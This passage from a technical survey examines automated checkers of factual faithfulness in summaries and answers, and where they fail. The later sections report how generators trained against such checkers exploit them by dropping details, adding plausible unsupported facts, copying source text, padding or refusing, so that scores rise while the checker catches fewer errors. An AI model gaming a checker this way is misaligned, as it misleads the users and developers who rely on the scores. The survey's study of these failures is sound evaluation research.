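GPT-4o-mini was the steadiest method in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests. It consistently scored corrected summaries above the originals, and its scores changed little after harmless edits and hardly at all when the researchers added empty phrases. Negation affected its scores somewhat. A model from the same family had written the harmless edits, which may have helped GPT-4o-mini on that test, but this wouldn't explain why the empty phrases had so little effect.

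The judge was weak when the document conflicted with what the judge had learned in training. The test used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs facts from Wikipedia with false versions and with documents rewritten to support the false versions. For example, if a document placed the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, the judge should score the claim that the tower is in Lyon higher than the claim that it is in Paris, because only the Lyon claim is faithful to the document.

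GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2 percent of cases with ordinary documents and 3.1 percent with the rewritten documents. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also narrowed. It still ranked the great majority of pairs correctly, but the increase in errors suggests that its own knowledge influenced its scores.

This kind of mistake matters most when a generator adds true statements from outside the document. For example, an LLM judge may pass the claim about Phyllis Schlafly and the Equal Rights Amendment because the claim matches its training data. The same risk applies when the document is fiction, contains a myth, or reports something that changed after the judge's training.

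The effect can be far larger when the judge has only a short answer to compare with. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models grade answers to factual questions against a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and told the judges to grade by it, so an answer that matched the new reference should have counted as correct. With randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 points on four sets of questions. Most of the drop came from rejecting answers that matched the new reference.

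The judges' prior knowledge seems to cause the drop in accuracy. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the answer the judge would have given, accuracy hardly changed. The drop was also smaller on questions about facts that change quickly, where models are less confident. Still, the results may not carry over to checking summaries. A random name given as the answer to a question about a goalkeeper looks like a mistake in the answer key, whereas a ConflictBank document puts the false claim in a coherent context. This may be why GPT-4o-mini did much better with full documents, although the two studies also used different models and measures.

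Newer reasoning models did much better at following the reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in the same test. Qwen3 30B lost between 13 and 49 points, but the version trained to reason before answering lost between 2 and 14. Size alone did not help, and larger models without such training sometimes did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Asking a model to reason was not enough either. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its loss on science questions grew from 49 to 66 points with random replacements but shrank from 22 to 18 with plausible ones. A more forceful instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss with random replacements to 34 points.

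*Task Matters* (2025) is more pessimistic about stronger models. It found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when grading, and suggests that newer models may be worse, because GPT-5.2 handled conflicts between a text and its own knowledge badly in other tasks. GPT-5's near-immunity in Lee and colleagues' test is more direct evidence, since that model was grading answers. But *Task Matters* also raises a problem for any remedy, because a judge that follows the supplied text more strictly could be more likely to obey instructions hidden in it.

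None of these studies tested whether a small, specially trained checker relies on memory when a document contradicts common knowledge. Such a checker should be less likely to do so, because it has learned fewer facts than a larger model. MiniCheck's training examples should also reduce this reliance, because they pair the same claim with documents that do and don't support it.

### Defences

One defence is to train checkers on examples where shortcuts fail, such as the contrasting Wikipedia passages in the VitaminC dataset. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) reports that models trained on this dataset did better on adversarial tests, while their accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks changed by less than half a percentage point.

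In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes and Herudek (2020) tested whether training on Adversarial NLI, a dataset people wrote to fool existing models, helped three models tell correct summary sentences from incorrect ones. They used 373 sentence pairs that Falke and colleagues had collected. Adding Adversarial NLI to the training data raised the share of pairs in which the model ranked the correct sentence higher from 71 to 75 percent for BERT, from 79 to 83 percent for RoBERTa, and by less than two points for XLNet. Small differences in wording still misled the best model. In one pair that differed mainly in the word "the" before "departmental elections", it gave the incorrect sentence more than ten times the probability of the correct one.

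Training on adversarial examples doesn't protect against every kind of change. Ramprasad and Wallace raised an early MiniCheck's scores with empty phrases, even though it had been trained on Adversarial NLI. Learning to classify that dataset's difficult claims may not teach a checker to ignore text that makes no claim. Mujahid and colleagues propose training on several harmless rewrites of the same text so that the checker learns to score them alike, but they did not test the idea.

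Chen and Eger tried combining different kinds of metric. They built test cases in which the faithful text changes the wording and the unfaithful one keeps it. For example, the original reports trade of more than $100 billion a year, the faithful version writes the number in words, and the unfaithful one copies the sentence but changes the amount to $814 billion. Metrics that measure similarity often prefer the copy. The researchers therefore took a weighted average of an NLI score N and a similarity score M, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

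C = wN + (1 − w)M

Adding an NLI score to the similarity metrics made them 15 to 30 percent more robust. This helps a developer who uses a similarity metric, but offers little to one who already uses an entailment checker. For summaries, the best weight for the NLI score was 0.8, so it made up most of the combined score. In the translation tests, robustness kept improving as the weight of the NLI score rose, which suggests that adding a similarity score to a checker would make it less robust.

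A checker's verdict also depends on how it uses its NLI model. When Chen and Eger compared summaries directly with their source documents, an NLI model given the full texts ranked the faithful summary higher in 72 percent of cases. The simpler version of SummaC, which runs the same NLI model on pairs of sentences, did so in 53 percent, close to chance. SummaC's averaging may partly explain the difference.

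Taking the minimum instead of the mean removes the benefit of padding, because adding a claim can never raise the lowest score. This works only if the pipeline scores each claim separately, which includes splitting any sentence that contains both an empty phrase and an error. But the minimum makes the verdict more sensitive to harmless rewording, since the whole text fails if rewording pushes a single claim below the threshold. Neither rule detects a misleading arrangement of supported claims.

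CORE, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, filters the claims before calculating the share that are supported. It uses NLI models to discard repeated claims and give little weight to obvious ones. If P is the estimated probability that a claim c is true given only trivial facts T, such as that the subject is a person, the claim's weight is:

w = −log P(c | T)

CORE gives a claim that is almost certain a weight near zero. With this filter, Mistral's normal biographies scored 50 percent, while the trivial ones fell from 83 to 36 percent and the repetitive ones from 78 to 22 percent. Unlike taking the minimum score, CORE doesn't fail a long text because of a single low score. But because CORE uses NLI models to filter claims, wording that misleads those models could also change which claims it counts.

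## What can mislead a reader although every sentence passes?

Even a perfect checker can pass a misleading text if it scores the claims separately, because readers also draw conclusions from their order and from what the text omits. *RCMN* (2026), a taxonomy of misleading public messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true.

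Chiang and Lee (2024) give an example in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. In a biography of Dick Hanley, Llama 2 13B wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has a swimmer of that name who was born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The biography scores 100 percent on FActScore because Wikipedia supports both claims, although they are about different men.

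Chiang and Lee address this by grouping the claims a reader would take to be about one person, then checking the whole group against that person's page. When human annotators did this for biographies by Llama 2 and Tulu, another open model, the scores were 8 to 16 percent lower than under FActScore. Grouping deals with shared names, but claims can also mislead when they are all about the right person.

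### Reordering, omission and selection

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give an example about a couple, Amy and Mike. In outline, the source reports three events:

1. Mike was violent towards Amy.
2. Amy broke up with Mike.
3. Amy went out with John.

Suppose a summary moves the source's last event to the front: Amy went out with John, Mike was violent towards Amy, and Amy broke up with Mike. The source supports every claim, but a reader will probably think that Mike attacked Amy because she went out with John.

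Readers often infer more than a sentence states. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses a sentence saying that John fought with Marilyn and decided to leave her. People take it to mean that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though both parts are true.

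For omission and selection, a good example comes from Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, a benchmark of invented scenarios. A 60-year-old client is comparing retirement investments, and the generator has six facts about a fund:

| In the fund's favour | Against it |
|---|---|
| Its annualised return over three years was 8.2%. | Its largest one-year drawdown in a decade was 18.0%. |
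| It paid a distribution in 11 of the last 12 quarters. | Its expense ratio is 1.45%. |
| It holds 140 securities across 9 sectors. | Its reduced-fee share class has a two-year holding requirement. |

If a summary says that a fund has a reduced-fee share class but omits the minimum holding period, a checker should accept the claim because the source supports it. A client who needs the money next year could then choose the fund for a discount they don't qualify for.

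A summary can mislead just as easily by selecting facts from only one side. If it copied the three facts on the left and left out the three on the right, it would pass any claim-level checker, but the client wouldn't learn from it that the fund once lost 18 percent in a year. Companies do similar things in their reports. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a benchmark built on enforcement cases, treats a disclosure as misleading if, for example, it attributes revenue growth to customer demand but omits that the growth depended on extended payment terms.

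### Why separate scores can't detect reordering

For reordering, there is a simple proof that claim-by-claim checking fails. As before, the checker M gives each claim cᵢ a score pᵢ = M(D, cᵢ) against the document D, and an aggregation rule A combines the scores:

S = A(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Suppose the aggregation function A is symmetric, like the mean or the minimum, so its result doesn't depend on the order of the scores. A reordered text contains the same claims, so the checker M produces the same scores in a different order, and the overall score S doesn't change. This is true of every reordering, however accurate M is.

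The AUC for telling faithful texts from reordered ones is therefore exactly 0.5. If N faithful texts have scores S₁ to S_N and each has one reordered version, the reordered versions have the same scores. AUC is the average over all N² pairs of a faithful text i and a reordered text j, where a pair counts as 1 if the faithful text scores higher, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise.

- If i = j, the two scores tie. These N comparisons add N/2.
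- If i ≠ j, the comparison of i with j has a mirror image, j with i. Either one of them gives 1 and the other 0, or both give ½, so each mirrored pair adds 1. There are N(N − 1)/2 such pairs.

The total is N/2 + N(N − 1)/2 = N²/2, and dividing by N² gives 0.5. A larger checker would do no better.

The proof assumes that each claim keeps its wording when it moves and that the checker checks it without the surrounding text, but neither has to be true. If a pipeline rewrote the second claim of the reordered story as "After Amy went out with John, Mike was violent towards her", a good checker would reject that sentence.

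Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) argue in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* that annotators should judge the meaning a sentence has in its context, which they define as the ordered sequence of sentences before it. In one of their dialogues, "he was 25 years old" means that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. Under this definition, moving a sentence can change the claim that needs checking.

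Pipelines restore names more reliably than conditions or relations. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 451 facts that SAFE, an earlier fact-checking method, had extracted from chatbot answers. About 13 percent were incomplete, and half of these had lost a condition. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20 to 50 percent or more, but left out the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappeared. Each answer also lost an average of 1.24 links of time or cause between facts. When annotators completed the incomplete facts in a second sample, about a quarter of the verdicts changed, and the number of supported facts fell sharply.

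### The MontageLie benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested reordering with MontageLie, a benchmark of 1,303 instances. Each instance has a source (a television transcript or a literary text), a correct summary and several reordered ones. To make the reordered summaries, GPT-4o-mini split the correct summary into events and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote up the events one at a time, instructed to present each one as happening after those before it.

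The program controlled how far each version departed from the true order:

Shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order / [n(n − 1)/2]

In the story of Amy and Mike, two of the three pairs are in the wrong order, so the shuffle degree is 0.67. The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, from easy (shuffle degree 0.80 to 0.90) to extreme (0.05 to 0.15), where the order is nearly right. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100, so a score of 50 is chance level.

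| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 51.1 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, whole text | 64.4 | 61.0 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, whole text | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |

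FActScore and SummaC have AUCs close to the 50 that the proof predicts. AlignScore also scores sentences separately but reaches 56.6, probably because GPT-4o-mini changed some of the wording when it wrote the reordered versions, which breaks one of the proof's assumptions. If AlignScore were detecting the order of events, it should do worse as the shuffling becomes subtler, but its AUC is nearly the same at all four levels. ROUGE, which only counts words and phrases shared with the source, also averages above 50, at about 54.

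The models that read the whole text get worse as the shuffling becomes subtler, so they seem to respond to the order. Larger models do better, since Qwen3 1.7B averages only 50.9.

These results may understate what an LLM judge can do. The models had to score each text from 1 to 5 based on whether the source supports the text's statements, and the prompt didn't mention order or cause. A judge that followed the instructions closely could reasonably have given a reordered summary full marks. The models also had to answer with only the score, and none of them was a frontier model.

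### Checking the order of events

Simply rejecting every text whose order differs from the source's would be a mistake, because a faithful summary can open with the ending and then go back. A checker has to work out when the text implies that each event happened. DoveScore, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, does this in three steps, using GPT-4o-mini for each:

1. It splits the text into event facts ("Dr. Lin submitted her resignation") and descriptive facts ("Octopuses have three hearts").
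2. It checks each fact against the source.
3. It sorts the supported events twice, by when they happen according to the source and according to the text. The order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists.

The final score weights the two kinds of fact by how common they are:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × F

E is the share of event facts that the source supports, F is the same share for descriptive facts, O is the order score, and α is the share of all facts that are events. The reordered story of Amy and Mike consists of three supported events, so E and α are both 1. O is 1 − 0.67, so the final score is 0.33 instead of 1.

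DoveScore's average AUC on MontageLie is 65.3, almost 15 points above FActScore with the same underlying model, which is strong evidence that the order check adds information. But DoveScore is only one point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, and at the extreme level it scores 57.9, slightly below GPT-4o-mini.

The order score counts every reversed pair of events equally, regardless of its importance. A summary of 20 events has 190 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the score by about half a percentage point, even if the swap makes a cause look like an effect.

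A text can also suggest a false cause while keeping events in the right order. Suppose a factory changed its supplier, then had a fire, then stopped deliveries. A summary that leaves out the fire makes the new supplier look responsible for the stopped deliveries. DoveScore would still give the summary a perfect score, because it only checks the facts that the text includes.

### Precision and coverage

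To penalise omissions, a developer needs two measures. Precision is the share of the text's claims that the document supports, which is what FActScore and most averages of checker verdicts measure. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of the facts the text ought to report that it does report:

Precision = supported claims / all claims made

Coverage = required facts correctly stated / all required facts

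If a text should report ten facts but reports only one, correctly, its precision is 100 percent and its coverage is 10 percent. Liu and colleagues found an example among Llama 3.1 70B's answers. A user asked why English was not the official language of the United States, even though its official documents are in English. The answer was that English is widely spoken but the country has no official language at the federal level. Its precision was 100 percent, but its coverage was 34 percent because it never explained why.

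Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured how much coverage changes the ranking of current models. The models had to explain strategic decisions in Formula 1, using timing data from 157 races. Coverage is easy to define for this subject. For a decision about when to change tyres, for example, a program can list each pit stop, the outcome and the time gained. A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and the program compared them with the data.

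The largest change was in Portuguese. The last column is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

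Grok had the highest precision but the lowest F1 score, while Claude had the lowest precision and the highest F1 score. Claude made nearly 12 claims per explanation and Grok made about four. Grok left out more than half of what mattered, but a developer who looked only at precision would have chosen it.

The ranking changed less in English. Claude and Grok had the two highest precision scores and, in the opposite order, the two highest F1 scores, while DeepSeek rose from last on precision to third on F1. High precision therefore doesn't always come from caution. Santillana found a clearer contrast between precision and coverage in English weather forecasts, where DeepSeek had the lowest precision of five models (0.864) but by far the highest coverage (0.850). The other four covered about half of the facts.

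Santillana also told the models to state every fact the data supported. Average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. He concludes that prompting doesn't explain the low coverage. But it is strange that asking for more facts produced so many fewer, and a scoring fault seems possible. Santillana reports that failed extractions in some earlier runs counted as zero coverage and reversed a ranking until he rescored the texts. No human judges checked the scores. The comparison of precision and coverage is convincing as a demonstration, but the exact figures are less certain.

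### What should the text have said?

A checker can test support with only the document and the claim, but to measure coverage it also needs a standard for what the text should have said. A summary has to leave out most of its source. In MontageLie, the sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260, so a list of everything missing would be useless. Someone has to decide which facts matter for a given reader and purpose.

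A coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing the list of required facts behind it, because the choice of list can change the figure greatly. Liu and colleagues measured GPT-4o's coverage on two sets of questions. Coverage was 77 percent when the required facts came from answers by four large models, and 17 percent when they came from people's answers on Reddit. The first figure is inflated because GPT-4o was one of the four models, and the Reddit questions may also have been harder.

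A text written by an expert isn't necessarily a good standard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 medical notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had material discrepancies, with an average of 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. In the first collection, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts. Models also have difficulty deciding what matters. Two frontier models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance until the researchers wrote explicit grading rules.

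The team then tested whether LLM judges could detect missing facts in medical notes. They made pairs of identical notes, then removed, added or altered a fact in one note of each pair. A judge succeeded if it scored the flawed note below the intact one, with ties counting half. Eight versions of a judge succeeded on 79 to 94 percent of pairs with added or altered content, but only 50 to 63 percent of pairs with omissions. Judges told to look for missing information did somewhat better, but none could usefully separate incomplete notes from complete ones when shown a single note, as they would be in real use.

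An omission leaves no text for a judge to examine. What helped was to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. This amounts to running an entailment checker in reverse, with the generated text as the document and the required facts as the claims. If y is the text and g₁ to gₘ are the required facts, then:

Coverage = (number of facts for which M(y, gᵢ) is greater than t) / m

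A small model may be well suited to identifying which source facts a response expresses. In the *JANUS* study, Qwen3 8B did this for each sentence of a response, and its labels matched the researchers' on 587 of 600 decisions. This was an easy version of the task because each fact was a single short sentence.

Making the list of facts a note should cover is harder. When Fox and colleagues used a crude list of about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover it, they flagged 98.7 percent of the complete notes. With a shorter, audited list and grades for importance, the pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told a model to make the list and check the note against it flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of the complete ones. Both methods are improvements,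 but they still miss most notes with omissions.

Most of the judges used one GPT-family model with reasoning turned off. A Gemini-family judge that could reason caught about 20 percent of the omissions without a list and raised few false alarms, so the problem may be less severe for stronger judges. That judge was still far better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

### Selection that coverage misses

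Coverage treats all required facts alike, so it can't tell a one-sided text from a balanced one. Take two summaries of the retirement fund, each reporting four of the six facts. One gives all three favourable facts and one unfavourable one, and the other gives two of each. Both have perfect precision and 67 percent coverage. Giannouris and colleagues measure the difference with a selection score:

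Selection = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

The balanced summary scores 0, and the one-sided summary scores 1 − ⅓ = 0.67.

In one experiment, 12 models received the same six facts in each of 160 scenarios, once with a neutral instruction and once with a goal, such as increasing enrolment in an insurance plan. The goal hardly affected which facts the models included, with the share of unfavourable facts falling only from 99.6 to 98.5 percent. Instead, the models put favourable facts earlier and described the facts in more flattering terms. In one summary, an annual maximum of $8,900 in costs became "just $8,900", and a rule that the plan covers outside care only in emergencies became an "emergency safety net".

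A checker would probably accept both phrases. It should reject the summary's claim that the rule keeps premiums low, because nothing in the facts supports it.

Two annotators compared the neutral and goal-driven versions of 50 summaries without knowing which was which. They judged the goal-driven version more misleading 56 percent of the time among the 25 pairs with the most measured distortion, and 14 percent of the time among the 25 with the least. The measure therefore captures something readers notice, though in many cases they saw no problem.

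With only six short facts, a model can easily include them all. A long report leaves far more room for selection, so the small effect on inclusion may not carry over to ordinary summarisation. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which studied how facts disappear when models discuss news articles, warns that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when much of the content is kept.

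### Is completeness the checker's job?

Many developers would say that a checker should test only support. Rashkin and colleagues take this view of their own framework, which they offer as a precondition for quality or as one measure among several. Fox and colleagues instruct their production judge that "omissions are NOT errors". In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, judges first decide whether the document supports a response, and a separate, later step disqualifies responses that don't properly address the request. For example, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report, and the model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. The reply is faithful, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

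Keeping the support and coverage scores separate is useful because a combined score can hide fabrication. A text with 80 percent precision and full coverage has an F1 score of 0.89, while a text with perfect precision and 75 percent coverage has 0.86. The first text ranks higher even though a fifth of its claims are unsupported, which is the wrong ranking for most uses of grounded text. A developer should set separate minimums for support and coverage, and should not describe a text as reliable if it has passed only the support minimum.

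This division of labour works for omissions but not for reordering. The reordered story of Amy and Mike implies that Mike attacked Amy because she went out with John. The source doesn't support that claim, so this is an error of support, and the checker misses it only because no sentence states the claim.

Chan and colleagues suggest making such claims explicit. A language model would list the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a text, and the system would check those against the source as well. A small checker could then reject the false cause like any other unsupported claim. The proposal is untested, and it depends on the model that writes the list. If the list omits a conclusion, the checker won't test it, and if the list includes conclusions that no reader would draw, the checker will reject faithful texts.

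## What happens when a generator is trained to pass a checker?

The generator usually becomes more faithful, but a growing share of its remaining errors are ones the checker misses. Its text may also become shorter, vaguer or closer to the wording of the source. The simplest example of the shift in errors is filtering, which leaves the generator unchanged but removes the outputs the checker rejects, so the errors readers still see are mostly ones it missed.

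### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose 80 percent of a generator's outputs are sound, 10 percent contain a wrong name and 10 percent contain a false cause. The checker catches 90 percent of the wrong names but only 10 percent of the false causes, and it passes every sound output. These are the results for 100 outputs:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong name | 10 | 1 |
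| False cause | 10 | 9 |
| **Share of outputs with an error** | **20%** | **11%** |
| **False causes as a share of errors** | **50%** | **90%** |

The filter nearly halves the error rate, so it is worth having. Running the same checker again wouldn't help, because it would return the same verdicts. If a developer trains the generator to imitate the outputs that passed, the training set contains nine false causal claims for every wrong name.

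A developer can also repair flagged outputs instead of discarding them. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three kinds of repair on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Deleting the flagged claims lowered the measured hallucination rate most, and rewriting them with a model kept the most content. Judges from three model families agreed on this order but disagreed widely on the size of the reductions. The paper warns that a repair pipeline can score arbitrarily well on a hallucination measure by deleting enough of the answer. A generator in training can likewise improve its score by writing less.

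### Rewarding a summariser for entailment

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed human evidence on this kind of training. Its generators were T5 models already trained on XSum, a dataset of about 200,000 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source, so many of its summaries contain facts that the source lacks. The checker was the 11-billion-parameter T5 model from *TRUE*. It was as large as the largest generator, so the study doesn't test a weaker model overseeing a stronger one.

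In each round, the generator writes a summary y of an article x, and the checker estimates the probability p that the article entails it. The reward for the whole summary is:

R = (1 − α) × log p + α × log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current generator gives the summary, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the starting model. The first term is 0 when the checker is certain of entailment, −0.7 when p is 0.5 and −4.6 when p is 0.01. The second term is a drift penalty, which lowers the reward when the generator favours summaries that were unlikely under the starting model. It is meant to keep the generator from losing its ability to summarise.

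Roit and colleagues trained one version with a weaker penalty (α = 0.1) and more varied sampling, and another with a stronger penalty (α = 0.2) and less varied sampling. For comparison, they also trained a model in the ordinary way on the 60 percent of XSum examples that the checker passed. The results for the largest generator were:

| | Starting model | Filtered training data | Reward, stronger penalty | Reward, weaker penalty |
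|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the checker | 63.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main idea | 61.6% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 34.3% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

Training on the reward clearly helped. It doubled the share of summaries that people judged to be supported and raised a separate measure based on questions and answers from 41.1 to 54.8. Filtering the training data helped much less. It raised the checker's pass rate by almost 11 points, but the share of summaries that people judged to be supported rose by only four points, which is within the margin of error.

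Yet the gap between the checker and the human raters hardly changed, from about 37 points before training to 38 after. The checker's rates and the raters' rates come from different samples, since the checker scored the full test set and people rated 100 summaries, with three raters for each. The published margins of 5 to 6 points are somewhat too narrow because they treat the three ratings of a summary as independent, but the 29-point rise in human support is far too large to be chance. Part of the gap also reflects the raters' stricter standard, since they were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation from the article.

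Although the gap stays steady, the share of errors the checker can catch falls sharply, assuming both rates would hold on the same summaries. Unsupported summaries made up 72.7 percent of the starting model's output. Even if the checker passed every supported summary, it must also have passed at least half of the unsupported ones (36.6 percentage points). After training with the weaker penalty, 43.4 percent of summaries were unsupported, and the checker must have passed at least 88 percent of those (38.1 points). It could therefore catch up to half of the unsupported summaries before training but at most about an eighth afterwards, so a developer who kept using it to monitor the trained generator would miss most of that generator's errors.

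### Dropped details and plausible additions

Roit and colleagues tracked how summaries of 200 articles changed during training with the stronger penalty and examined 60 cases in which the checker's verdict flipped. Most went from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of the 60, the generator dropped a detail. For example, one summary reported that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, and a later version left out the suspicion of manslaughter. In 13 cases, the generator replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. In 16, it changed the main claim, and in 8 it swapped one detail for another. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

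On this dataset, dropping details seems to have mostly improved the summaries. Raters found the shorter summaries more concise and more likely to capture the main idea. They judged only 23.6 percent of the original XSum summaries to be supported, so the articles probably never contained many of the dropped details. Dropping details would do more harm in a medical note or a financial report, where the reader needs them and only a measure of coverage would reveal the loss.

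The smallest generator, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to about half the length of the originals, while generators with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed their length only slightly under the same settings. One explanation from Roit and colleagues is that the drift penalty depends on the starting model. A large starting model gives uninformative summaries a low probability, so a generator that writes them incurs a penalty. A small starting model may give them a higher probability, which would make the penalty smaller.

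People judged 39 of the 100 summaries from the most faithful generator to be unsupported. In 28 of these, the generator added a local detail, usually a name, number, place or job title. The checker passed most of these 28. For example, one article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Of the other 11 unsupported summaries, 5 contradicted the article and 5 contained larger inventions.

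The checker may have accepted such details because it had learned them in its own training, the same weakness seen earlier in LLM judges. If so, the reward encouraged the generator to add facts that both models had learned. A much smaller checker might reject more of these details, but the study didn't test one. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of training can't remove errors that the checker doesn't detect.

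### Small checkers and newer summarisers

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) comes closer to pairing a weak checker with a stronger generator. Ye and colleagues scored summaries with two methods that need little compute, the histogram version of SummaC and a measure of sentence similarity, and trained generators with up to seven billion parameters.

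For each article, the generator wrote two summaries with nearly the same wording. The researchers kept a pair only if both methods preferred the same summary, which removed about 27 to 37 percent of the pairs. They then used preference learning, which makes the preferred summary more likely relative to the other without computing a reward during training. In early trials that used a score directly as the reward, generators often lost their ability to summarise unless both the generator and the scoring model were large.

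The table gives the results on XSum. AlignScore, a checker not used in training, scored the summaries, and GPT-4o-mini compared their overall quality with that of the starting model's summaries.

| Generator | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | Trained summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4 billion parameters | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0% |
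| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 7 billion | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0% |

The older generators gained a lot and the newer ones very little. The newer ones had less room to improve, but they may also have been making errors that the two methods couldn't detect. AlignScore is sensitive to shared words and harmless edits, so some of the gain could reflect biases it shares with SummaC. Still, ChatGPT also judged more summaries correct after the generators were trained, and it found fewer errors of most kinds.

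When judging overall quality, however, GPT-4o-mini usually chose summaries from the generators without this training. The explanations Ye and colleagues prompted it to give favoured more detailed summaries, and the trained generators had left details out. The researchers consider some of this detail unnecessary, and an LLM judge may favour detail too readily. The study did not test which summaries human readers prefer.

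Better generators also gain less from training when there is no checker to exploit. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) trained generators to prefer good summaries over good summaries in which the researchers had planted errors. This raised the faithfulness score from 0.72 to 0.77 for a generator with half a billion parameters, and from 0.95 to 0.96 for one with seven billion. Ordinary training on the good summaries alone did just as well for the larger model. A small improvement in a strong generator is therefore not good evidence that the checker is too weak.

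### Copying and empty sentences

A summary is supposed to be short, so a dropped detail is hard to call a fault. Question answering is a clearer test because the reader wants particular information. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained four generators of three to nine billion parameters to answer questions in their own words, using retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that MiniCheck 7B classified as supported.

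This reward favours copying. Let ρ be the share of sentences that the generator copies, s_c the share of copied sentences that the checker supports, and s_a the same share for sentences the generator writes itself. Then:

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, MiniCheck judged 95.8 percent of the sentences that the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 copied to be supported, but only 84.7 percent of those it wrote itself. If the model copied 70 percent of its sentences instead of 40 percent, the reward would rise from 0.89 to 0.92, even though the sentences it wrote itself would be no more reliable.

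The checker isn't wrong to prefer copied sentences. In RAGTruth, where people labelled the errors, 1.9 percent of copied sentences and 12.2 percent of the others contained one. The fault is in using support as the whole reward. The next table compares Qwen3.5 on ASQA before training and after four kinds of training:

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers included |
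|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
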